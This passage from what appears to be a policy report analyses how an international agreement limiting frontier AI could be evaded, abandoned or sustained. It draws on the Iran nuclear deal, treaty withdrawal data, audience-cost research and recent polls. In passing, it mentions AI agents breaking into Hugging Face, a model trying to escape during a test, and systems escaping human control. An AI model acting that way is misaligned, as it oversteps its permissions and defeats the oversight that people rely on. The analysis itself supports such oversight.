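Companies might also evade the rules without government help, for example by training several models, each below the compute limit, and then merging them into a more capable system. A regulator that relied on the company's paperwork would see only legal training runs. If American intelligence discovered the merged system, the US government would probably assume that the Chinese government had ordered the evasion.

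However, the pollution campaign also shows that Beijing can overcome local resistance when it cares enough. The cheating declined after the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. China's civil nuclear industry offers a better model for a treaty. International inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the party. An AI treaty could likewise demand competence and access instead of independence, since foreign inspectors can count chips whether or not the local regulator answers to the party. This would work well against evasion by companies and provinces, but it would not help if the leadership itself wanted to cheat.

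Inspectors could look for early signs of capture by comparing local officials' reports with independent measurements. If electricity use at a group of data centres rises by 30% while their declared computing stays flat, somebody should ask why before the next annual report.

### Gradual disuse

Some agreements lapse without anyone deciding to end them. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary promise to limit the harm their products could do to elections. The accord expired at the end of that year, and Kraus notes that the next conference made no effort to replace it. Governments can lose interest in an agreement in much the same way.

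In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that only about half of the international economic organisations she studied were fully alive. About 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals.

Disuse would weaken an AI agreement faster than most trade agreements, because somebody has to keep revising its technical limits. The first signs are likely to be mundane, such as ministers sending deputies to meetings, deputies later sending junior officials, and posts in the inspectorate staying vacant. A party that still takes the agreement seriously may keep complying for some time before it notices that the other has stopped.

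### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal is the most instructive political failure because its inspectors had some of the strongest powers any government has accepted. Iran agreed to it in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, put most of its centrifuges into storage and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

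American officials estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, could visit the enrichment plants daily. It also monitored the supply chain from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. In ten reports between January 2016 and May 2018, the agency found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. Iran twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors, but the excess was less than 1% and Iran corrected it both times. The Trump administration also certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017.

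Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would eventually expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The European parties wanted to keep the deal, but the United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most of them left. Iran therefore lost much of what it had gained by complying.

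Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while it pressed the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. It ended the extra inspections in February 2021, began enriching to 60% that April and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. In early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about twelve days. By June 2025 Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

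On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of separate obligations under its basic inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August Britain, France and Germany began the snapback process for restoring United Nations sanctions. The sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return. The sanctions returned in late September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

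The deal formally lasted about ten years, but it kept Iran within its central limits for only about three and a half.

As its designers had hoped, verification gave the other governments good reason to believe that Iran was complying, and accurate measurements when Iran stopped. But inspectors checked only Iran's side of the bargain. Nobody had comparable powers to check whether lifting sanctions was bringing Iran the trade it expected, or to make Washington keep the sanctions lifted. An AI agreement that offered China chips in return for limits on training would need a way to check the deliveries as well as the training.

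The inspections also depended on the deal they were supposed to protect. After Iran restricted access, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and later visits could not fully recover the missing information. An AI chip registry would become outdated faster. At the growth rate used earlier, it would be missing about 56% of the world's computing power after one year without access.

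The physical steps Iran took under the 2015 nuclear deal outlasted the political commitment to it. Iran could restart its centrifuges, but it had to rebuild its stock of enriched uranium from a small base, which took years to become as threatening as it was in 2025. An AI agreement that removed or destroyed chips would leave a similar delay after a collapse, while one that paused training but let both countries keep installing chips would leave a much shorter delay.

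### How often governments leave

Agreements are usually less fragile than cases as dramatic as Iran can make them seem. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) uses notices of withdrawal to count 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in those years, or 3.5%, had lost even one member. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those from the late 1940s. Some of the exits were routine updates, as when a government replaced an old labour convention with a revised one.

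Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted 488 exits from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals, according to the political science site Good Authority. These came from 127 countries and affected 17% of organisations. The number has not been rising over the past 10 to 15 years, despite the attention given to recent cases.

Converting these counts into annual rates makes them easier to compare with the risks discussed earlier. The last row of the table is a rough count of six American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia: the two 1972 agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, the INF Treaty, START I, the 2002 Moscow Treaty and New START. They were in force for a combined total of about 100 years, counting New START only until Russia's suspension, and three of them ended early.

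| What the count covers | Exits | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaties, 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 0.1–0.3% of ratifications in most periods |
| International organisations, 1914–2022 | 387 withdrawals | Withdrawals in 2% of country-years, across all of a country's memberships |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, 1972–2023 | 3 | 3% of agreement-years |

The withdrawal rate for treaties is a poor guide to an AI agreement between two great powers. Helfer excluded bilateral treaties, which governments leave much more often and which end when one party leaves. The rate for organisations is also a poor guide, because it is calculated per membership. A country that belongs to 50 organisations and leaves one every 50 years has an annual rate of only 0.04%.

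*Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identifies more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. An agreement on frontier AI would have features of both security and economic agreements, so it is unclear how reassuring this finding is.

The arms control record is the closest comparison, but three endings are too few for a precise estimate. They are consistent with a 3% chance of an agreement ending in any given year, but also with 1% or 8%. At 3%, an agreement would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 40% chance of lasting thirty. Two of the three endings, those of the INF Treaty and New START, involved disputes about compliance. The United States left the third, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned.

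An AI agreement's annual risk of failure would probably be higher than 3%, since the technology changes faster than missiles did and companies have more money at stake. Plan A's implied annual risk of 6.3%, which includes serious impairment as well as collapse, therefore looks plausible and perhaps a little optimistic.

States that withdraw do not always mean to leave for good. Von Borzyskowski has argued that they often use withdrawal to negotiate changes, according to UNU-CPR, the policy research centre of the United Nations University. Helfer describes how the United States gave notice that it would leave an aviation treaty, obtained better terms on airline liability and then withdrew the notice. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* observes that many regional powers that leave organisations come back with little changed.

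Giving notice of withdrawal as a bluff would be far riskier with an AI agreement. If the United States did so, China might begin preparing forbidden training runs the same day, and the agreement could then collapse even though the United States had only meant to threaten withdrawal.

### Whether the major powers want an agreement

The historical rates cover only agreements that governments were willing to make. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding statement that dozens of other countries, including China, endorsed. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit.

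The refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, at least for Britain. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Those complaints would not be a reason to reject a more specific agreement. Kraus notes that Britain later held its first AI dialogue with China and that its AI institute signed a memorandum with Canada's. The American refusal fits better with a general dislike of international AI rules.

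Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major power has an incentive to propose terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries on AI. Washington would distrust anything China proposed, and both governments would have to expose valuable secrets to inspectors. Smaller powers have too little leverage to change this. Chatham House largely agrees, and expects that durable rules may emerge only after a crisis, when governments have more to lose from doing nothing than from cooperating.

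But domestic law gives Washington control only over American companies. It cannot stop a Chinese developer from losing control of a dangerous system, or from building one that threatens American security. If American leaders feared either outcome, they would need Beijing's cooperation. Washington's new incident channel with China suggests some movement toward such cooperation, although it is also the sort of narrow arrangement that Leicht thinks possible.

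Leicht also argues that governments are still working out how important AI is, and that they may reopen the compromises in a signed agreement each time they revise their view. The EU's AI Act began as a fairly technical law about consumer products. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the advisers who had drafted it, and the law almost failed. Similarly, a president who came to see AI mainly as a jobs issue might have little patience with an agreement about biological weapons.

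Leicht therefore recommends preparing short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency. This would help governments act quickly, and if one part of the arrangement failed, the rest could survive. But the fear that produces an agreement in a crisis can fade, and the interests behind it can change. His own example, the Washington Naval Treaty, became possible in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Japan, another signatory, decided that the limits no longer suited it. It gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

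## What the public and affected groups can see

People at home judge an international agreement by the parts they can see, which are often the parts that make it look bad. By 1934, the naval limits had few defenders left in Japan. Naval officers knew how many ships the treaty stopped them from building, but nobody could tell how many more Britain and the United States would have built without it.

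### Who sees what

An agreement's existence, costs, benefits and violations can each be public or hidden. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention was public from the start, but the Soviet Union hid its violation of the treaty for years. The table gives a rough idea of what each group would see under a published cap on AI training.

| Group | Existence | Costs | Benefits | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
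| Voters | The headline, rarely the details | Later, through jobs, pensions and delayed products | Hardly any | Only if somebody tells them |
| AI companies and investors | Every clause that affects them | At once, in cancelled training runs and share prices | Some, if rivals have to slow down too | Their own, but rarely a rival's |
| Chip makers | Every clause that affects them | At once, in lost orders | Very few | Sometimes, in suspicious orders |
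| AI researchers | Most of the text | At once, in forbidden experiments | Some, from testing dangerous models | Those inside a secret project, before anyone else |
| The military | All of it, including secret parts | Early, in programmes it has to give up | A rival's restraint, through intelligence | Some of a rival's, through intelligence |
| Legislators | The text and secret briefings | Quickly, from employers in their districts | What officials tell them | What officials tell them |

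The disruption caused by AI restrictions is the easiest effect for the public to see. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, which the company could do only by switching them off for everyone. Its customers would have noticed straight away.

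Violations are much harder to see. Amir therefore prefers rules that each government would want to follow whatever its rivals did, such as human control over lethal force. Such rules need little outside scrutiny, but a cap on training does need it, because each government would gain by breaking the cap in secret.

### How visibility protects an agreement

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment to another country. Fearon introduced the idea in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. A leader who publicly threatens force and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to voters. Because backing down would do this damage, the other country has more reason to believe the threat. Other scholars have since applied the same reasoning to treaties.

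Audience costs can deter cheating when the foreign penalty is too small to do so alone. Suppose a government would gain 3 by cheating, and the other side has a 60% chance of finding out and would then impose a penalty of 4. The expected penalty is 2.4, which is less than the gain. If the government's own voters have a 40% chance of hearing about the breach and would then impose a penalty of 2, the total expected penalty rises to 3.2, which is more than the gain.

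The effect should be stronger against open withdrawal, because the public can see it. But it depends on what the president promised. A president who campaigned against the agreement, as Trump did with the Paris accord, keeps a promise by leaving it.

Voters as a whole may not care much whether their government complies with an agreement, so the reaction of particular groups can matter more. Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) uses a game-theoretic model to study these domestic constituencies, or groups with a stake in compliance. In the model, a government's decision depends on how many votes each group can move and how well informed the group is.

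In a hypothetical case, breaking an AI agreement would win the government votes from the 3% of the electorate who work in the industry and would notice immediately. The government would lose votes from another 5%, but only from those who heard about the breach. If half of them would hear, the government would lose 2.5% and gain 3%, so it breaks the agreement. If inspectors publish their findings and 70% would hear, it would lose 3.5%, so it complies, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

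Publicity can also mobilise people who stand to lose from compliance, as Stephen Chaudoin points out in a working paper discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013). If the published findings also alerted another 1% of voters who want the agreement broken, the government would gain 4% by breaking it and lose only 3.5%.

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still answer to a domestic audience. Jessica Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that leaders in many autocracies answer to officials or generals who can remove them. That audience is probably weak in China today, because Xi Jinping has purged many of its potential members. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have more domestic protection on the American side, at least against a quiet breach.

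### What the experiments found

Leaders try to avoid making threats they will have to abandon, so there are few clean historical examples of audience costs. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, instead studied them with experiments inside opinion surveys. He told American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out from the beginning, while others read that the president had threatened to drive out the invaders and then done nothing.

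In both versions, the invasion succeeded and no American troops fought. Yet 49% of respondents disapproved of the president after the empty threat, compared with 33% when there had been no threat. This difference of 16 percentage points is the audience cost. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among politically active people.

Losing 16 points would hurt any president, but keeping a commitment can hurt more. Trager observes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. The same kind of comparison is missing for AI. For example, a president who would lose 5 points by breaking a cap on training might lose 10 by keeping it through a stock market crash.

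An AI agreement is mostly a promise not to do something, which differs from a threat to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public that values consistency should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, as well as one who threatens to act and then backs down. Its survey experiment found a penalty for breaking the promise, but a smaller one than for backing down.

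Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) reports the most relevant experiment for AI, because it concerns an agreement and separates people by their existing views. He asked Americans about a president's trade policy and told some that it would break an international agreement. People without strong views on trade reacted to the broken agreement, while those who already favoured free trade or protection cared mainly about whether they liked the policy.

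If AI works the same way, only people who have not yet taken sides would punish a president for breaking an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that Tomz's 16-point penalty applies only to them. If they are 40% of the public, the president loses 6.4 points overall. If years of partisan argument reduce them to 15%, the loss is 2.4 points. An agreement could therefore lose much of this protection simply because AI became a normal political issue.

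Audience-cost theories assume that citizens can observe a government's defections, as Bearce and Cook (2015) point out. In the survey experiments, researchers tell every respondent about the breach, but in practice many people may not hear about it. If only 30% of the undecided 40% heard, the 6.4-point penalty would shrink to about 2 points. Bearce and Cook also describe the experimental results up to that time as somewhat mixed. Overall, audience costs look real but too small to preserve an agreement that a president strongly wants to leave.

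### How visibility endangers an agreement

The costs of an agreement tend to fall on a few people who know exactly what they are losing. Suppose a cap on training costs three chip makers $60 billion a year and is worth $200 a year to each of 340 million Americans, or $68 billion in total, so the country gains overall. Each chip maker would lose $20 billion a year and will hire lobbyists, while someone with $200 at stake may not even write to a senator.

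Many voters would have interests on both sides of this calculation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A slowdown that cut their value by a fifth would erase nearly 7% of the country's wealth, and people would see the loss in their retirement accounts the same week.

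The benefits are harder to see. If a cap prevents a catastrophe, people see the same thing they would have seen if there had never been any danger. Before 2000, for example, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to fix computers that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed on 1 January, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. They had some reason to think so, because several countries that did much less also had few problems.

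Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better in counties that received more disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented over $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. The federal government still spent around sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Relief usually arrives as a payment with an obvious source. A levee may not stop a flood until the president who funded it has left office, and even then voters cannot see the flood they would otherwise have had.

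On this evidence, a president who signs an AI agreement should expect little credit for it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) gives more reason for optimism. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% preferred preventing disasters to providing relief, while 20% preferred relief. Even among Republicans and people who distrust the government, a clear majority chose prevention. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only slightly.

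Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because nobody tells them about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, whereas politicians may not publicise prevention because they wrongly believe that voters prefer relief. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting prevention, and the sample was not random. But American ballot measures for disaster prevention have passed about as often as other measures.

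Both studies can be right. Federal preparedness spending was between $1 and $4 per person over each three-year period that Healy and Malhotra examined, so voters could easily have missed it. Because their study measures the reward for prevention that few people noticed, it is weaker evidence about a large, well-publicised programme, such as an AI agreement would be.

Publicity would be wasted if voters did not care about prevention, but if they care and do not hear about it, inspectors can help by reporting what the agreement has stopped, such as a forbidden training run they halted or a model that tried to escape during a test. The risk is that opponents will cite the same incidents as proof that the agreement is failing. The reports will be more convincing if they appear on a regular schedule than if a government releases one whenever it wants favourable coverage.

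Governments can also reduce the losses that people see. In the example above, the public's gain of $68 billion is large enough to compensate the chip makers in full. Paying companies for idle chips would be unpopular, but it might cost less than fighting them every year.

### Whether secrecy helps governments cooperate

Since publicity can help opponents as much as supporters, governments may want to keep parts of an agreement secret. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue for such secrecy in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government often learns about a violation from spies or intercepted messages, and may stay silent because presenting the evidence would reveal its sources. An international organisation that can protect secrets will receive more of this evidence and can act on it.

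Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which from the 1990s onwards became better at protecting intelligence. They find that its members then shared more intelligence and that suspected nuclear facilities became less common. An AI inspectorate would also need to be able to protect intelligence, since a tip about a hidden data centre would often come from an intelligence service.

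Carnegie and Carson give another reason for discretion in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). Some governments comply only because they believe most others do. Exposing a violation may convince them that cheating is common and lead them to cheat too. In the trust dilemma described earlier, where each side prefers to comply if the other does, a well-publicised accusation could do more damage than the violation itself.

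Governments can also keep part of a bargain secret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but kept the promise private because he feared how Congress and NATO would react. The missiles were gone by the following April, and most Americans did not learn of the deal for years. But the deal required only a single action, and neither side had to change its laws or keep complying for a decade.

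A longer-lasting secret deal will probably leak, and when it does, nobody is ready to defend it. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia in return for peace. French newspapers published the details within days. The British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned ten days after the agreement. The plan was probably indefensible, but the government had also not prepared anyone to defend it.

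Even routine confidentiality can look like a cover-up. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency made separate arrangements with Iran for inspecting a military site and kept them confidential, as it normally does with such documents. American opponents of the nuclear deal called them "secret side deals", a phrase that was easier to repeat than an explanation of the agency's rules. The agency could have weakened this criticism by announcing the arrangements at the start and explaining why their contents were confidential.

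The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the rate used earlier for whistleblowers, a secret shared by 200 officials has a 63% chance of coming out in the first year and 99% within five.

A cap on training would be even harder to keep secret, because the companies would have to know the limit to obey it, and investors would soon ask why they had stopped building larger models. Secrecy would also be harder in the United States because the Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send international agreements to Congress, although it can show sensitive ones to the foreign affairs committees in confidence.

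Carnegie and Carson's case for secrecy is much stronger when applied to evidence than to obligations. Inspectors can keep a source secret without weakening support for the agreement. If the limits are secret, voters cannot notice a breach, and the groups that benefit from them do not know they have something to defend.

### What Americans tell pollsters

An AI agreement would start with a sympathetic public in the United States. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% said they would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important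 for the government to keep AI under human control.

Support for a particular policy depends on the choices pollsters offer. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports majority support for an AI pause bill that would also ban superintelligence. *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Egyptian news site El Balad, covers a Quinnipiac University poll that let people choose between four speeds. Only 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until experts could assess its safety, while 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would go faster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

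People who would accept a pause may prefer a slowdown if given the choice. On this evidence, Plan A's gradual approach would win public support in the United States more easily than MIRI's long halt.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, and 77% wanted to slow or pause development, so at least 46% must have held both views. The two views can be consistent. An agreement that slowed both countries would give these respondents much of what they want, unlike a slowdown by the United States alone.

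However, these questions are about speed and safety, not the terms of a treaty. A voter who wants slower development may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or to a clause that lets Beijing block an increase in the cap. Opponents would concentrate on those details. Support for a real treaty would probably be lower than support for slowing down, but pollsters would have to describe the terms to measure the difference.

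A majority also has little effect if its members vote on other issues. If one in fifty of the 77% who want to slow or pause AI would change their vote over it, they would make up 1.5% of the electorate. If one in ten of the 19% who want the current pace or a faster one would do so, because their jobs or savings depend on the industry, they would make up 1.9%, and a politician counting votes would side with the minority.

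The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres have become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms. Someone who opposes a local data centre, though, may be thinking about electricity bills and have no opinion about frontier training. The newspaper also reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. But few people think either party would handle it better, so a voter who cares about AI has no obvious way to act on that concern.

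About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so the parties differ but have not yet split into opposing camps. This is an advantage, since in Chaudoin's terms there may still be many people who would react to a broken agreement because it was an agreement. If one party adopted an AI treaty as its own cause, the treaty would gain committed supporters but might lose these people.

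### A constituency inside the companies

Voters can punish a government that breaches an agreement, but they would rarely see the breach. Some AI researchers would see it first, and those who think their own work is dangerous have a direct interest in an agreement, but researchers are too few to matter in an election.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reports that it urges the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signers acknowledge that competition prevents any one company from slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming explosion in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

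The letter is good evidence that such a constituency exists and that it spans more than one company. Many of the signers own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable, which makes their warning more believable. But the 1,200 signers are a small fraction of these companies' employees; Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. The signers may include many of the most important researchers, or relatively few.

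Their independence is also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. That might mean that the employees have persuaded their employer, which would greatly help any agreement. It might also mean that OpenAI sees an advantage in limits that bind its competitors. An employee who signs with the chief executive's approval takes little risk, but would take much more by reporting that the company had broken an agreement.

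In the mid-1980s thousands of American academics pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles. The programme went ahead, although Congress gave it less than Reagan had requested. This suggests that experts can strengthen the position of sceptical legislators even when they cannot stop a president.

An agreement could make the letter's signers more useful by giving them specific rights. Besides the whistleblower protection discussed earlier, it could name an official who must receive their reports and let them speak to legislators in confidence. In Dai's model, this would make voters better informed without changing what they want.

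All of this would work mainly in the United States. Chinese researchers may have the same worries, but organising a public letter asking Beijing to slow down its companies would be far more dangerous for them. Relying on employees to expose violations would therefore put American companies under closer scrutiny than Chinese ones. American negotiators would have to make up the difference with inspections, and opponents in Congress would notice the imbalance.

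### Whether a crisis would create lasting support

Even when the public and employees are worried, governments may not act until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Chatham House argument that a crisis could open the way to durable rules. The crisis might be a failure that spreads through financial markets, an attack by autonomous weapons or a system that escapes human control. Everyone would see the danger at the same time, and opponents would temporarily be unable to block a response.

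Wilkinson and colleagues draw on earlier disasters. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The 2007–08 financial crisis produced new rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. They conclude that what follows a disaster depends on whether people see it as a shared international problem, whether somebody has the recognised authority to act, whether governments already have institutions for working together, and whether the main countries' interests align.

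They also warn that the opportunity closes as attention moves elsewhere or the old interests recover. An agreement that starts in a crisis has to survive long after it, so it is important to look at what happened to earlier agreements that began this way.

Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. One requires a country to warn its neighbours of an accident that could affect them, and the other concerns emergency help. Both are still in force, and they require very little of a government in a normal year.

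More demanding responses have fared worse. Bank regulators agreed on the Basel III rules in 2010, but fifteen years later several governments were still delaying the last parts under pressure from their own banks. After Covid-19, World Health Organization members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had left the negotiations.

Public support may fade less than these delays suggest. Gilens and colleagues repeated their main questions in autumn 2023, when Covid had largely left the news, and still found strong support for preventing disasters. People apparently kept their opinions but stopped paying attention. This loss of attention seriously weakens an agreement, because a government fears voters only when they are following what it does.

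As a rough illustration, if public attention halved every six months after a crisis, a treaty ready in five months, as the Chernobyl conventions were, would still have 56% of the original attention, while one that took three years would have less than 2%. This is a good reason to draft agreements in advance, as Leicht and the Chatham House paper both recommend. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend that governments agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable.

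A draft agreement can save months of negotiation, but it cannot keep the public interested for the next decade. In the first year, while opponents were still weak, governments would have to set up safeguards that do not depend on public attention. They could give an inspectorate its own budget, get companies to pay for the new monitoring equipment early, or pass a law that requires a public vote before the government can leave the agreement.

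Axios lists the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face among the events that led to demands for a slowdown. By the time of the Quinnipiac poll, President Trump and technology executives had agreed on voluntary safety measures, with no new binding rules. An incident that frightens experts but causes little visible harm may be enough to produce voluntary commitments, but probably not a treaty.

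### What to publish, share or keep secret

Designers can choose a different audience for each kind of information. The obligations and the evidence of benefits should reach the widest audience, while unproven accusations should stay within a small group, at least at first. In the earlier example of an inspection system, only 32% of alarms were real, so a government that published every alarm would wrongly accuse its partner about two times in three.

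| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The limits, duties and exit terms | Everyone | Voters and affected groups cannot defend rules they have never seen |
| The expected costs and any compensation | Everyone | Companies will publicise the costs anyway, and may exaggerate them |
| How many inspections took place and how many a government refused | Everyone, on a fixed schedule | Regular reports reassure the public and make obstruction visible |
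| Near misses and forbidden runs that inspectors stopped | Everyone, without dangerous technical details | Otherwise the agreement's benefits stay invisible |
| Confirmed serious violations | Everyone, once the accused government has had a short time to respond | Voters can punish a breach only if they hear about it |
| Unresolved alarms | The parties, with a deadline for an answer | Most may be false, and a public accusation makes compromise harder |
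| The registry of chips and their locations | The parties and inspectors | Inspectors need it, but so would thieves and saboteurs |
| Intelligence about suspected violations | A few inspectors, and selected legislators in confidence | Governments will withhold it if they fear for their sources, but some outside check is necessary |
| The sites due for inspection and the sensitivity of sensors | The inspectorate alone | A cheater could use them to avoid detection |
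| Model weights and training methods | Their owners alone | Inspections must not become a route for theft |

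## Writing terms for exit, renewal and breakdown

Drafters of an AI agreement must decide how long it will run, how a party may leave, when the limits may rise, and what happens to the chips and models if it ends. Older treaties offer plenty of wording for the first two questions but very little for the others. Lennart Finke surveyed weapons and environmental treaties for *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose.

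### Legal form

A government can abandon a political statement at any time, but it needs a legal basis to leave a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaties with no exit clause are the hardest to leave. A party may withdraw from one only if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It may also leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when they signed, and now face radically different obligations.

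Finke thinks this last rule might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the parties could hardly claim not to have foreseen this, since researchers already write about it. It would be safer to give that case its own clause.

Domestic law can also affect how easily a country leaves an agreement. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking the Senate. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him and lost. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or a new act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI agreement from a change of president, although no court has ruled on whether the NATO law is constitutional.

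Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects a less formal arrangement. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together continuously instead of just signing one document. Constant contact would help the two governments under Plan A adapt to new technology. But the American-Soviet alliance broke down within about two years of victory, so informal cooperation also needs agreed terms for ending it.

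### Fixed or unlimited duration

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos makes the main argument for a fixed term in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). Governments often cannot tell in advance how an agreement will divide its benefits. If the agreement is permanent, each government fears being stuck with a poor share, and one that does get a poor share may leave. A fixed term lets governments see how the benefits are divided and then renegotiate, so this flexibility can make an agreement last longer.

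Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy and West Germany were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently on untested terms, so the treaty ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Koremenos also explains that a trial period teaches less the more a country's fortunes change for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and that renegotiation is burdensome. Nobody knows how a cap on AI training would divide the gains, which by her reasoning favours a short first term. But if China narrowed the gap during that term, the cause might be the agreement or its own chip industry, and five years might not be enough to tell which.

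An agreement with an expiry date also weakens as the date approaches. Developers who expect no renewal can use the final year to prepare, and everyone who wants the limits to end knows when to lobby, as Finke points out. In the repeated game, if cheating takes four periods to discover, a government that is sure the agreement will expire within four can cheat without ever facing the response.

New START illustrates the risk. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The United States and Russia extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire and only two weeks after a change of American president. Keeping the limits beyond February 2026 therefore required a new arrangement.

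Russia proposed to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for at least another year, but without its monitoring. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* appeared. The treaty expired on 5 February. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that any future agreement must cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026).

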